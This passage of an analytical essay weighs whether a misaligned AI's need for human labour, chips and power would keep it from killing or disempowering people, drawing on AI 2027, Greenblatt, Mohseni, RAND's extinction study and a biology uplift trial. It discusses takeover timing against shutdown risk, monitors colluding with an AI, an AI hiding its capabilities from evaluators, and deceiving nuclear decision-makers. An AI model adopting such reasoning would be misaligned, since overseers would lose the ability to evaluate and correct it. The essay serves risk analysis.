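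So the model depends on people being worth more to the AI alive than whatever would replace them. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at mining zinc, its computing power might be more useful elsewhere, in which case it would gain by leaving the mining to them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on their website If Anyone Builds It. They argue that happy, healthy, free people are hardly ever the most efficient way to achieve anything, and give the example of chess, where a human-AI team now does worse than the AI alone.

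Comparative advantage doesn't answer them. It explains why the AI would gain by trading with people who are there anyway, but people also use land and energy that the AI might prefer to use for machines. Thompson has the better argument while the AI can't build enough of those machines. Once it can, he needs another reason for it to leave people the land and energy they use, and he suggests that they could pay it to limit the harm it does them.

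### Whether the AI needs chips now or only later

Heninger's critics also say that the AI doesn't need to be able to make chips on the day it kills everyone, as long as it is confident it can make them before the old ones wear out. It would inherit all the world's chips, spare parts and fuel, and could run only a small part of its hardware while it learned to make more.

A commenter on *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* thinks an AI could keep a data centre's storage running for a decade without maintenance by leaving many drives switched off as spares and keeping extra copies of the data. The silicon chips, which are the hardest parts to manufacture, are also less likely to fail than fans and capacitors. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect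 an AI to use the computers, robots and factories people have already built until it can replace them with its own.

These replies weaken Heninger's point about chips more than his point about power. Spare drives are useless without electricity, and a grid without operators would probably fail long before the chips did. The AI would need a source of power that a few robots could maintain, such as solar panels next to a small number of computers. That seems much easier than running a continental grid, but the AI would have to set it up before acting and then rebuild an industrial economy with little computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares's AI avoids this problem if people keep everything running while it builds, but it would then still depend on them.

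Heninger would still call such a plan a gamble because nobody has tested it. That is true, but an AI deciding whether to try it would compare it with the alternatives, most obviously waiting.

### What the AI risks by waiting

People might discover that the AI is misaligned and shut it down, or they might build a rival AI with different goals. Another commenter on the same post considers these the two biggest threats to an AI that leaves humans in control, far more important than having to build its own mines and power plants.

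Suppose the AI expects to become self-sufficient in ten years if it waits, and has a 5% chance each year of being shut down or overtaken. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so it should act early only if it thinks it has a better than 60% chance of rebuilding its supplies after killing everyone. If the risk is 20% each year, its chance of lasting falls to 0.8^10, or about 11%, and even an early attempt that would probably fail might look better than waiting.

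Both calculations assume that the AI could kill everyone as easily now as in ten years, and that it doesn't mind the delay. A weak AI that expects to become stronger has more reason to wait than they imply. But they show that long-run goals don't guarantee restraint, because even a patient AI that loses little by waiting ten years loses everything if it is then shut down.

The same danger affects the AI that taxes people. Olson observes that an autocrat who expects to lose power soon gains more by confiscating any property worth more than the taxes he would have time to collect on it. In the zinc example, an AI with a *δ* of 0.95 taxes people if it expects to keep control, but it would take everything at once if it thought its chance of losing control each year was more than about 30%.

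This means that the more likely we are to catch a misaligned AI, the less reason it has to spare us for the sake of its future. That is hardly a reason not to try to catch it, because an AI that we shut down in time can't harm anyone. But we can't simply add the protection we get from being useful to the protection we get from being vigilant.

### Alive, but not free

An AI could escape the risk of shutdown without losing its workers if it took control of people and kept them alive. One commenter on the hardware post expects it to hold humans in something like a prison or a zoo, with no real power. A reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* thinks a greedy AI could become self-sufficient fastest and with the fewest resources by keeping some humans around, possibly for several generations.

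An AI may not need many people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions would be enough to sustain AI systems, which is roughly 1% of humanity or less. The AI would have to keep others alive to feed and supply these workers, but its need for workers gives it no reason to spare everyone. Heninger's argument is therefore a reason for an AI not to cause extinction, but a much weaker reason not to cause mass death.

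Thompson acknowledges that enslavement fits his model. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them over time, and it would avoid pointless cruelty because that lowers output. He counts this as a form of protection, but it covers people only as far as they are productive. Enslavement also removes the bargaining power people have in his last case, since an AI that can force them to work need not pay them in advance.

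Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own subsistence to justify guarding them. An AI would likewise have little or no reason to keep humans if machines made their labour nearly worthless. People might fare badly even while they remained useful. The forum post *The AI apocalypse myth* argues that AI systems would be committing mass suicide if they exterminated us, but a reply notes that humans depend on animals too, which has gone badly for livestock.

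Under the definitions of the four outcomes, people who live this way with no prospect of regaining control are permanently disempowered. They also stay alive only while the AI needs their work. The AI researcher Richard Ngo said that an earlier version of the argument about failing hardware seemed a good argument against suddenly killing humans, but not against "gradually automating away all humans".

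## The view that long-run goals are as dangerous, only later

This view centers on Ngo's worry about automating humans away. An AI with a constructive goal may need people today, as Heninger argues, but only until machines can do their work. After that, it would have no reason to spare them, so its need for human help delays the danger from long-run goals but doesn't reduce it.

During the delay, people could discover that the AI is misaligned, but they could also build the machines that will replace them.

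### Help that nobody has to ask for

Companies automate factories, laboratories and AI research because it makes money, and because a company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. A misaligned AI with a constructive goal needs the same robots, power plants and chip factories, so it could do good work and let people pay to build them.

This is a problem for premise 3, which concerns an AI that is short of help. A constructive goal may well take far more people than a destructive one, as premise 2 claims. But if millions of people would do the work anyway, the AI isn't short of help.

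Competition also makes help hard to withhold. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni proves that when an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, each group ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. If one group asks for more, the others will undercut it. Suppliers have leverage only if they act together or if nobody else can supply the same thing. So an AI could depend heavily on humanity as a whole while almost no company or country could bargain with it.

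### The sequence in AI 2027

The race ending of AI 2027, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, follows a misaligned AI as it stops depending on people. In late 2027 an American company called OpenBrain has warning signs about its best system, Agent-4, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4 to keep growing. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup immediately, but people could probably still shut it down, so it gets what it needs through ordinary politics and business instead.

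| When | What people do for the AI | Why they do it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | Company and government leaders give it more autonomy | Its advice is excellent, and China is only months behind |
| 2028 | Investors put trillions of dollars into special economic zones, and workers build factories there | Profits, very high salaries and an arms race |
| 2029 | Countries around the world open more zones | Early investors have become trillionaires |
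| Early 2030 | Governments let it expand into areas where people live | There are trillions more to earn, and it has captured government and the media |

Agent-5 directs the building workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses, much as Cotra and Lee imagined. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories, and by the end of 2028 the factories produce a million robots a month. By late 2029, most diseases can be cured, and only a few niche industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy. Everyone else either does a job that is no longer needed or lives on a generous basic income.

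A merged American and Chinese system has replaced Agent-5 by this time. It waits unusually long before turning on people, because each gain in power makes success more certain. For about three months in 2030 it builds around humans, and then it kills them all because they are in the way.

The AI 2027 scenario doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion. AI 2027 says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. A summary of the ending says the AI is easy to deploy widely because the humans in the scenario are doing what they "wanted to do anyways".

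The story is useful because every helper has an ordinary motive and none of them needs to know how it ends. It isn't evidence that any of this will happen, and its writers say they aren't particularly attached to it. Its weakest point may be the monitoring, which fails for more than two years because the systems that watch Agent-5 are either obsolete or colluding with it. If even one of them had worked, people would have had a long time during the building to discover what Agent-5 intended.

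### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

In *AI 2027*, people die because they obstruct construction. *But why would the AI kill us?*, by Nate Soares, gives several other reasons why an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people might kill them.

One reason is energy. Soares recalls that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. This would give the AI a slightly earlier start, not a lasting supply. The sun matters much more. An AI that surrounded it with energy collectors would freeze the Earth, even if it did nothing else to us.

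Soares also points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that the second might be a serious rival. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them all forever. When a reader objects that we haven't killed all the cows, he replies that the horse population fell sharply after the car was invented. The remaining horses survive largely because some people enjoy having them, and Soares thinks we don't know how to make an AI feel that way about us.

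Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies in the comments that Soares should have put numbers on this. He guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. Sparing people would mean keeping the Earth habitable during rapid industrial growth, which might delay the AI by about a month. One trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. He argues that if the AI cares about us even slightly, that concern would outweigh what it would gain by killing us. Another commenter answers the point about rivals in the same way, arguing that even several superintelligent police officers for every person would take few resources.

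This doesn't refute Soares, because a completely indifferent AI has no reason to give up even a trillionth of its resources. He replies that an AI might well care a little about something similar to humans, and then build an improved version instead of keeping the originals. *AI 2027* ends like this, with bioengineered creatures that resemble people about as much as corgis resemble wolves, sitting in offices and approving of everything the AI does.

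### Deaths during the takeover and deaths afterwards

Christiano still thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. He considers the most likely cause to be conflict between AI systems, in which a lead of a few days could decide who gets most of the resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, reaches a similar total by separating three causes. The AI might kill people to take or keep power, kill them later as a by-product of industrial growth (for example, by boiling the oceans), or want them dead for some reason of its own, perhaps because people featured so heavily in its training.

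| Cause | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| A wish to kill people | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if growth doesn't cause extinction | A quarter of people on average | 5% |

Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction. If humanity avoids extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, so on average a takeover would kill about half of everyone alive. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. His figures assume a takeover has happened, and even the survivors would be permanently disempowered.

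Even a very weak wish to keep people alive could be enough to stop an AI from killing them as a by-product of industrial growth. Greenblatt, like Christiano, thinks sparing them would take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. The same wish probably wouldn't protect people during a takeover, when killing them might decide whether the AI wins. Greenblatt expects more deaths in a takeover by a weaker AI, which would have more trouble securing its position without killing people. An AI that waited until it was overwhelmingly strong might therefore kill fewer people while seizing power, and it might want to keep human allies for a while.

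The small wish to spare people could come from the AI's training, or from an expectation of meeting aliens who would reward it for keeping us alive. Greenblatt puts the chance of some such motive at about 85%, with a 20% chance that it wouldn't be enough if it existed. It might not be enough if the AI were too impatient to accept a month's delay, were racing against other AI systems, or never got round to something it cared about so little. Overall, he thinks there is about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient.

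One commenter thinks there is at most a 10–15% chance that the AI would care about us even a little. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 12% and keep his other numbers, his 70% falls to about 10%. So most of their disagreement about industrial growth concerns whether an AI misaligned enough to take over would still care about us at all.

### When people stop being worth their cost

Mohseni's model assumes an AI that doesn't care about people. Three quantities determine when such an AI could still make a bargain with them that leaves both sides better off.

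There is one unit of resources in total. People receive a share *x* of it, and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is

1 − e^(−*sx*),

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI makes *s* larger, which means that people can be as well off as before with a smaller share. This share, *x*_h, is the one at which *sx* equals 1, so *x*_h = 1/*s*.

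The AI is fully productive only if people receive at least a share *x̄*, which keeps their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they receive less, the AI produces a fraction *θ* of what it otherwise could with the same resources. *θ* therefore measures the AI's independence from humans, from 0 for an AI that can produce nothing without us to 1 for an AI that doesn't need us.

Let *κ* be the output of a fully productive AI that has all the resources. If it keeps everything for itself, it produces *κθ*. If it leaves people a share *x* that is at least *x̄*, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). Sharing is better for the AI only if *x* < 1 − *θ*, and people are better off than before AI only if *x* > *x*_h. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

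*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*_h).

Suppose *s* = 5 and *x̄* = 0.3. People need a share of more than 0.2 to be better off than before AI, but they need 0.3 to stay productive, so the larger figure sets the limit. The bargain is no longer possible once *θ* reaches 0.7.

| Independence *θ* | AI's output if it keeps everything | AI's output if people get 0.3 | Does the AI gain by sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|
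| 0 | 0 | 0.7*κ* | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5*κ* | 0.7*κ* | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.7*κ* | 0.7*κ* | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9*κ* | 0.7*κ* | No |

At a *θ* of 0.7, the AI would still lose 30% of its productivity without people, but it would also have to give up 30% of the resources to keep them working. The restraint can therefore end well before the AI can do everything for itself. The condition depends on how much the AI needs people and how much they need in return, but not on *κ*, so an AI a thousand times as capable would stop sharing at the same point.

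People might also get no warning. Just before the bargain disappears in this example, they receive at least 0.3 of the resources and their payoff is about 0.78, above the old 0.63. They would be richer than ever until the AI stopped gaining from the arrangement, as they are in *AI 2027*.

With other parameter values, people lose out sooner. A bargain guarantees them only what they would have if negotiations failed, which may be less than they had before AI. If *x̄* is smaller than *x*_h, an AI with a strong bargaining position can give people enough to keep them working but less than they had before. In Mohseni's example, *s* = 3, *x̄* = 0.05, and the AI's bargaining power grows with its independence. People fall below their old payoff when *θ* is about 0.34, although a bargain that would benefit both sides remains possible until *θ* reaches 0.67.

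### Threats, care and what the model assumes

People could also protect themselves by being able to damage the AI. If it is fully independent, they keep their old payoff only if they could destroy more than a fraction *x*_h (a fifth when *s* = 5) of its potential output. If the AI's output doubles while the damage they could do stays the same, the fraction they could destroy halves, so the threat eventually stops protecting them unless it grows along with the AI.

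Otherwise an independent AI has to care about people. Mohseni supposes that it gives the human payoff a weight *α* and its own goal a weight 1 − *α*. For people to be better off than before, *α* must be at least

*κx*_h / (*κx*_h + 0.63).

If *x*_h is 0.2, this is about 0.76 when *κ* is 10 and 0.997 when *κ* is 1,000. In the second case, the AI would have to care about almost nothing except us.

That seems to contradict Greenblatt and Christiano, who think a tiny amount of care might be enough. This is partly because they ask what would keep people alive, while Mohseni asks what would leave them as well off as before. But the value of *x*_h matters more. If people needed only a billionth of the resources and *κ* were still 10, a weight of less than one in ten million would be enough. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether our needs will shrink faster than the AI's use for resources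 grows. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology reduces those needs only up to a point.

The claim that the AI needs nearly perfect care for people rests on Mohseni's premise of insatiable goals: as the AI becomes more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it compared with their value to people. If the AI's goal can be satisfied, much less care may be enough. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. Where the AI was very independent, had a strong bargaining position and could make conflict very harmful to people, the median weight it needed to give people was 0.98 if the value of its goal grew with its capability and 0.51 if it didn't. These results depend on the parameter ranges he chose, so they aren't forecasts.

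Mohseni proves the condition on *θ*, but he assumes that *θ* will rise as AI becomes more capable. He also assumes that people's threats will weaken relative to the AI's output, that the AI's bargaining power will increase, and that people will have more to lose from conflict. He concedes that the AI's dependence need not end if new tasks for humans keep appearing. The model therefore shows the point at which restraint would fail, but not whether or when we will reach it.

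It does help to explain why people might miss the chance to stop. They could halt the transition while the AI still needs them, and they would have good reason to, because the AI will soon be too strong for them to hold it to a promise of good treatment. But if people are likely to halt any AI they know to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to appear less capable than it is, and evaluations would then fail when people most needed them. Mohseni shows that even an AI that cares about people has this reason to hide its capability, as long as it values being allowed to continue and loses little enough by hiding.

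### Whether dependence favours helpful AI

Mohseni mostly treats the AI as a single party that bargains. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, consider AI systems that need not plan or bargain. They model competing families of systems, where each family shares a design and spreads or dies out according to how well its members reproduce. A system can use some of its resources to help people or put them all into making more copies of itself. Occasionally a failure strikes a whole family at once, and people restore some of the copies.

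Helping people uses resources in normal times, so it spreads only if it brings some advantage after a failure. For that to happen, the AI must still need people to restore it, and people must accurately pick out the systems that helped them and restore those. If people restore helpful and selfish systems alike, natural selection favours no help at all, however much the AI needs them.

Lo and Zhao derive thresholds for both conditions. Suppose that failures strike in 2% of AI generations, that helping costs a system 10% of its resources, and that people offer no reward for it in normal times. Even if people never misjudge a system and the AI can't restore itself at all, selection favours helping in only 0.02/0.10, or 20%, of actions. If the AI can't restore itself but people make mistakes, this falls to zero when their accuracy drops to about

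(0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02) / (0.98 × 0.10 + 0.04) ≈ 86%.

If people make no mistakes, it falls to zero once the AI's own capacity for restoration reaches about a fifth of theirs, because

0.02 / (0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.20.

As in Mohseni's model, the AI doesn't have to be anywhere near self-sufficient before dependence stops protecting us.

Both conditions can weaken without anyone intending it. AI families gain by investing in their own repairs, and as the number of systems grows, a fixed amount of human help can leave each one with too little to matter. Judging which systems deserve help takes effort but benefits everyone, so people are tempted to leave the work to others. Regular rewards could make up for this. If the extra reward that helpful systems can expect in normal times is at least as large as what they give up by helping, selection favours systems that always help.

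Lo and Zhao also find that AI's dependence on humans gives us some protection. If AI families can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population leaves them more vulnerable to failures, and their numbers fall before they can reduce ours to zero. This result is close to Heninger's conclusion, but it doesn't require an AI that understands its own interests. Lo and Zhao's result depends on a deliberately simple equation for human population growth, in which helpful AI activity raises growth and selfish activity lowers it.

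### Whether a stronger AI has less reason to fight

Matthew Barnett draws the opposite conclusion from the loss of human influence. In a discussion of his post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argues that as people become less important, they become easier to harm but others have less reason to harm them. Hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with them might have a reason to fight them.

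Barnett would give AI systems rights to own property and make contracts while they are still too weak to take over. A misaligned AI that wanted paperclips could then earn money and buy them. If it used theft or violence instead, it would risk being switched off and getting no more paperclips. He thinks most misaligned AI systems would do better by trading than by fighting, just as people with very different values live under the same laws.

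He recognises that we kill many wild animals by clearing forests and building roads, without having anything against them. But he expects people to fare better than animals because they can negotiate agreements and might keep up by enhancing their own abilities. AI systems might also adopt rules that protect weaker parties, since each system could one day be weaker than its successors.

A critic in the same discussion thinks Barnett relies too much on human psychology. Most people don't consider whether murder would benefit them, because they want to fit in with those around them. The critic thinks AI systems without that wish would look for harmful strategies and use any that benefited them. The critic accepts that a negotiated settlement can be better for both sides than a fight, but expects the terms to get worse as people have less to offer, until the AI systems might offer them only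 a painless death if they don't resist. That would technically still be better for people than a war they would lose. Barnett doubts that even extortion would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth. He expects people to get at least a comfortable retirement.

Mohseni agrees with part of this. If the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, people lose nothing when it stops dealing with them. But he notes that it wouldn't have to start a war to harm them. It could outbid them for land, energy and materials, and an AI with insatiable goals would want all three. Laws could prevent this only if something enforced them, and once people were too weak to do so, they would probably have to rely on another AI to enforce the laws and need it to care about them.

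Barnett's argument works best against the fear that an AI would hunt down people who posed no threat to it. It is less reassuring about people who live where the AI wants to build. His case for law is also strongest early on, when people can still switch off an AI that breaks its agreements.

Barnett makes one exception, which supports premise 3. Property rights would not restrain an AI that wanted to violate them as an end in itself, or any other AI whose final goal conflicted with peaceful cooperation. He thinks such AIs are a small subset of the possible ones, so he doesn't regard them as a reason to reject his proposal.

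## The view that killing everyone also takes a great deal of help

An AI that wants every human dead is the clearest case of Barnett's exception, since no trade or law could reconcile its goal with ours. Premise 1 suggests that such an AI could succeed with a few helpers. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, studied what it would have to do. Their results suggest that the premise is wrong about extinction, even if it is right about mass death.

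### RAND's three scenarios

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, describes the study in his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to wipe out. They tried to refute the hypothesis by working out how an AI might kill everyone. They did not consider whether an AI would want to, and they counted only the complete loss of the species as extinction.

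RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate overheating of the planet. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes its conclusions.

| Threat | RAND's verdict | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Too few warheads to reach everyone or ruin all farmland |
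| Engineered pandemic | Unclear whether it is a likely extinction risk, but the team can't rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate overheating | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear what AI would contribute | Manufacturing on a huge scale that nobody must notice |

Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. But ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites a model in which a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, although a rival model predicts milder effects. One route RAND considered is an AI deceiving the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If that worked, deceiving a handful of people might be enough to cause billions of deaths, as premise 1 claims, without causing human extinction.

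Overheating the planet would take far more help. Vermeer estimates that it would require a few hundred million tonnes of industrial output, which is less than the plastic people produce each year but still enough to occupy a whole industry. The workers might not know what they were contributing to. The AI would also have to hide the plan from international monitoring for as long as production lasted, so it would need many people to work for it and many others not to interfere.

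Vermeer's article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat and says that an engineered one could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. RAND's report is more cautious, saying only that the team could not determine whether the scenario presents a likely extinction risk. Both identify the same difficulty, that the AI would have to find and kill the people the disease had missed.

The team therefore ruled out one of its three scenarios and left two open. The report calls overheating "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". Vermeer's summary, that it would be very hard for AI to get rid of us all, is consistent with these findings, but someone who reads only the summary could easily think that RAND found extinction nearly impossible.

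### What the AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. One is the objective of doing so, and the other three concern human cooperation or something that replaces it.

| Requirement | Where human cooperation comes in |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Nowhere, unless a person gave the AI this objective |
| Control of the key physical systems | People run these systems now, so they must act for the AI or let it in, unless robots can do the work |
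| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing | Some people have to help, and everyone else has to fail to interfere |
| The ability to carry on without human support | Machines have to take over from helpers who are dead or in hiding |

According to RAND's report, an AI in the pandemic scenario would need either human assistance or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. During the preparation, it could use whichever was easier to get. Near the end it would need robots, because a plan to kill everyone has to kill the human helpers too.

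Vermeer adds that none of the three scenarios RAND examined could happen by accident. This seems right, but those scenarios don't cover every way an AI might kill people. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI that causes extinction because it is indifferent to human survival, for instance by modifying the Earth's environment on a large scale. Greenblatt's 15% chance of extinction from industrial growth refers to a similar scenario. An AI that could do this would probably have its own industrial base and be pursuing a constructive goal, so this possibility doesn't support premise 1.

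### The last 800,000 people

A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

| Share of people killed | Survivors, out of eight billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Even 8,000 survivors might be enough. The estimate of a few thousand is rough, and much would depend on who the survivors were. Eight thousand people who lived near each other and knew how to farm would have much better prospects than 8,000 scattered individuals. But a death rate of 99.99% falls short of extinction unless the true minimum is hundreds of times higher than estimated.

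No known pandemic has come close to killing everyone. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. He cites an estimate that the diseases European colonists carried to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Engineered diseases could be worse, but experts disagree about how much. He reports that one pair of researchers considers the chance of extinction from them extremely low, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. Both are judgements about something that has never happened, and Ord's critics think his estimate is too high.

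The survivors would also be the hardest people to kill, because they would be those who were far away, had isolated themselves in time, or were resistant to the disease. The more frightening the pandemic, the sooner other communities would close their borders.

Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 200 isolated communities of 4,000 people each, and that the AI has a 99% chance of destroying any one of them. Its chance of destroying all of them is

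0.99^200 ≈ 13%.

To have a 90% chance of destroying every community, the AI would need a success rate of about 99.95% against each one. Humanity survives if any one community does, which reverses the helper calculation, where one willing person in a thousand was enough for the AI.

An AI that failed to destroy a community could try again. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, allowing three attempts per community raises the chance of destroying any one of them to 99.9%, and the chance of destroying all 200 to about 82%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. The real chance could be higher, because a weakness that the communities shared might doom them all, or lower, because people who had survived one attempt would probably be better prepared for the next. Repeated attempts also take time, and the AI has to keep working throughout.

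An AI determined to kill everyone could hardly count on nature to kill the survivors of a first disaster, even if their risk of extinction was high. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 1% at most over 10,000 years. The true risk after a modern collapse could be much higher, because many survivors, unlike our distant ancestors, would not know how to live without shops and power stations. According to RAND's report, as quoted in The Sociable, the risk of extinction could be high even with a viable surviving population, because people would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

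### When the helpers are dead too

People who help to prepare a pandemic might believe they are doing ordinary work, but nobody would believe that once the pandemic had killed most of humanity. The AI would then need people to go after the remaining communities, and those it could ask would be ill, in hiding or looking after their families. It might promise to spare those who helped, but it would eventually have to break that promise, and many of them would suspect this.

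The infrastructure that AI depends on would also almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, according to RAND's report. The AI would therefore need machines that could keep it running and act against the survivors. It wouldn't have to be fully self-sufficient, because the machines would only have to outlast the last human, not copy themselves. Fuel and spare parts stored in advance might be enough for a short campaign, but people on remote islands or in well-stocked shelters might hold out for years.

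Extinction is still a destructive goal, since the AI has nothing left to do after the last death. Until then, though, pursuing it is much like pursuing a constructive goal, because the AI has to keep running, maintain its equipment and overcome people who are trying to stop it. So premise 1 may be true of mass death but false of extinction.

This also weakens premise 3. Suppose an AI could cause mass death ten years before it could run an industrial economy on its own. If extinction requires most of the machines that such an economy needs, the AI might be able to cause it only a year or two before it could do without people. It could try to shorten the wait by preparing the follow-up while people were still at work, but it would then need more human help early on, and there would be more for other people to notice.

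Some helpers might also want the AI to stop short of extinction. The closest historical example of people who wanted to kill everyone is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out deadly local attacks. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, it hoped to wipe out all of humanity except its own several thousand members. Not all of them would have worked on weapons, so we can't infer much from the cult's size about how many people such a project needs. But even complete success would have left about as many survivors as Vermeer thinks could revive the species. Leading states that ran major biological weapons programmes had even less reason to want everyone dead, since they presumably expected their own populations to survive.

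### What RAND's critics say

Failing to find a route to extinction doesn't show that there is none. Critics object that RAND's study looked at only three kinds of threat, all familiar, and that nobody can list everything a far more intelligent AI might think of. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review lends this some support, because he thinks technologies nobody has developed yet may well be the greatest direct risk of human extinction.

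Defenders of RAND reply that critics who believe in another route should describe it, since even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly ask anyone who claims that one action could destroy civilisation to name the action. This request is reasonable in most debates, but it is more awkward here because someone who knew of an effective way to kill everyone would have a strong reason not to publish it.

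One convincing scenario would refute RAND's hypothesis, but no number of failed attempts to find one could prove it. The team's failure to find a conclusive scenario is some evidence that extinction is hard to bring about, though the evidence is weaker for an AI far cleverer than the team than for one roughly as clever.

RAND's report acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine several methods, in which case no single method would have to reach everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that a disease might be more dangerous alongside other disasters, but he still calls total extinction "a very high bar, even for multiple of these threats in combination".

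Other critics think RAND used the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without killing everyone, and could then kill people whenever and however it liked. They point to the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or roughly one in 8,000. If an AI could make humanity surrender in the same way, the 200 isolated communities would be much less of an obstacle, because the AI would have centuries to deal with them.

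This is a good objection to treating RAND's results as a measure of the danger from AI, but it doesn't show that premise 1 is true. The Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country, so a low death toll didn't mean the invader needed few people. An AI that held power for centuries would likewise need soldiers, officials or machines to enforce its rule. Permanent control is a constructive goal. The critics' scenario is closer to Mohseni's worry about an AI that gradually stops needing us than to a small conspiracy.

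Critics also doubt that an AI would have to wait for capable robots, since it could hire people or trick them into doing the physical work. They may well be right about the preparation, but money would be worth very little after most people had died.

### Whether AI can turn beginners into skilled helpers

Even a plan for mass death needs people who can do the work. If AI could teach a beginner to do an expert's job in the laboratory, it could use any willing person, trained or not. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own. There is some evidence, though, on whether AI can teach beginners the laboratory skills they lack.

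It comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that model the practical side of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. These were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

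Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show whether AI helped or hindered them.

However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

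After seeing these low numbers, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the interval includes both a slight reduction in the success rate and more than a doubling. People with AI also tended to get further before they gave up or ran out of time, and at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more of them completed the step than people without AI. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

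The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which made the trial easier than real life in one important respect. Participants also did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one continuous project. So the result doesn't mean that one beginner in twenty could do the whole job. Even if it did, an AI would need an average of twenty willing beginners to get one success. It would have to find them before anyone reported it, which would be nearly impossible if it told them the truth.

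### Later models and better-trained people

The best models of 2025 did much better on written questions than at helping beginners in the laboratory. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer, and that video may teach manual skills better than text.

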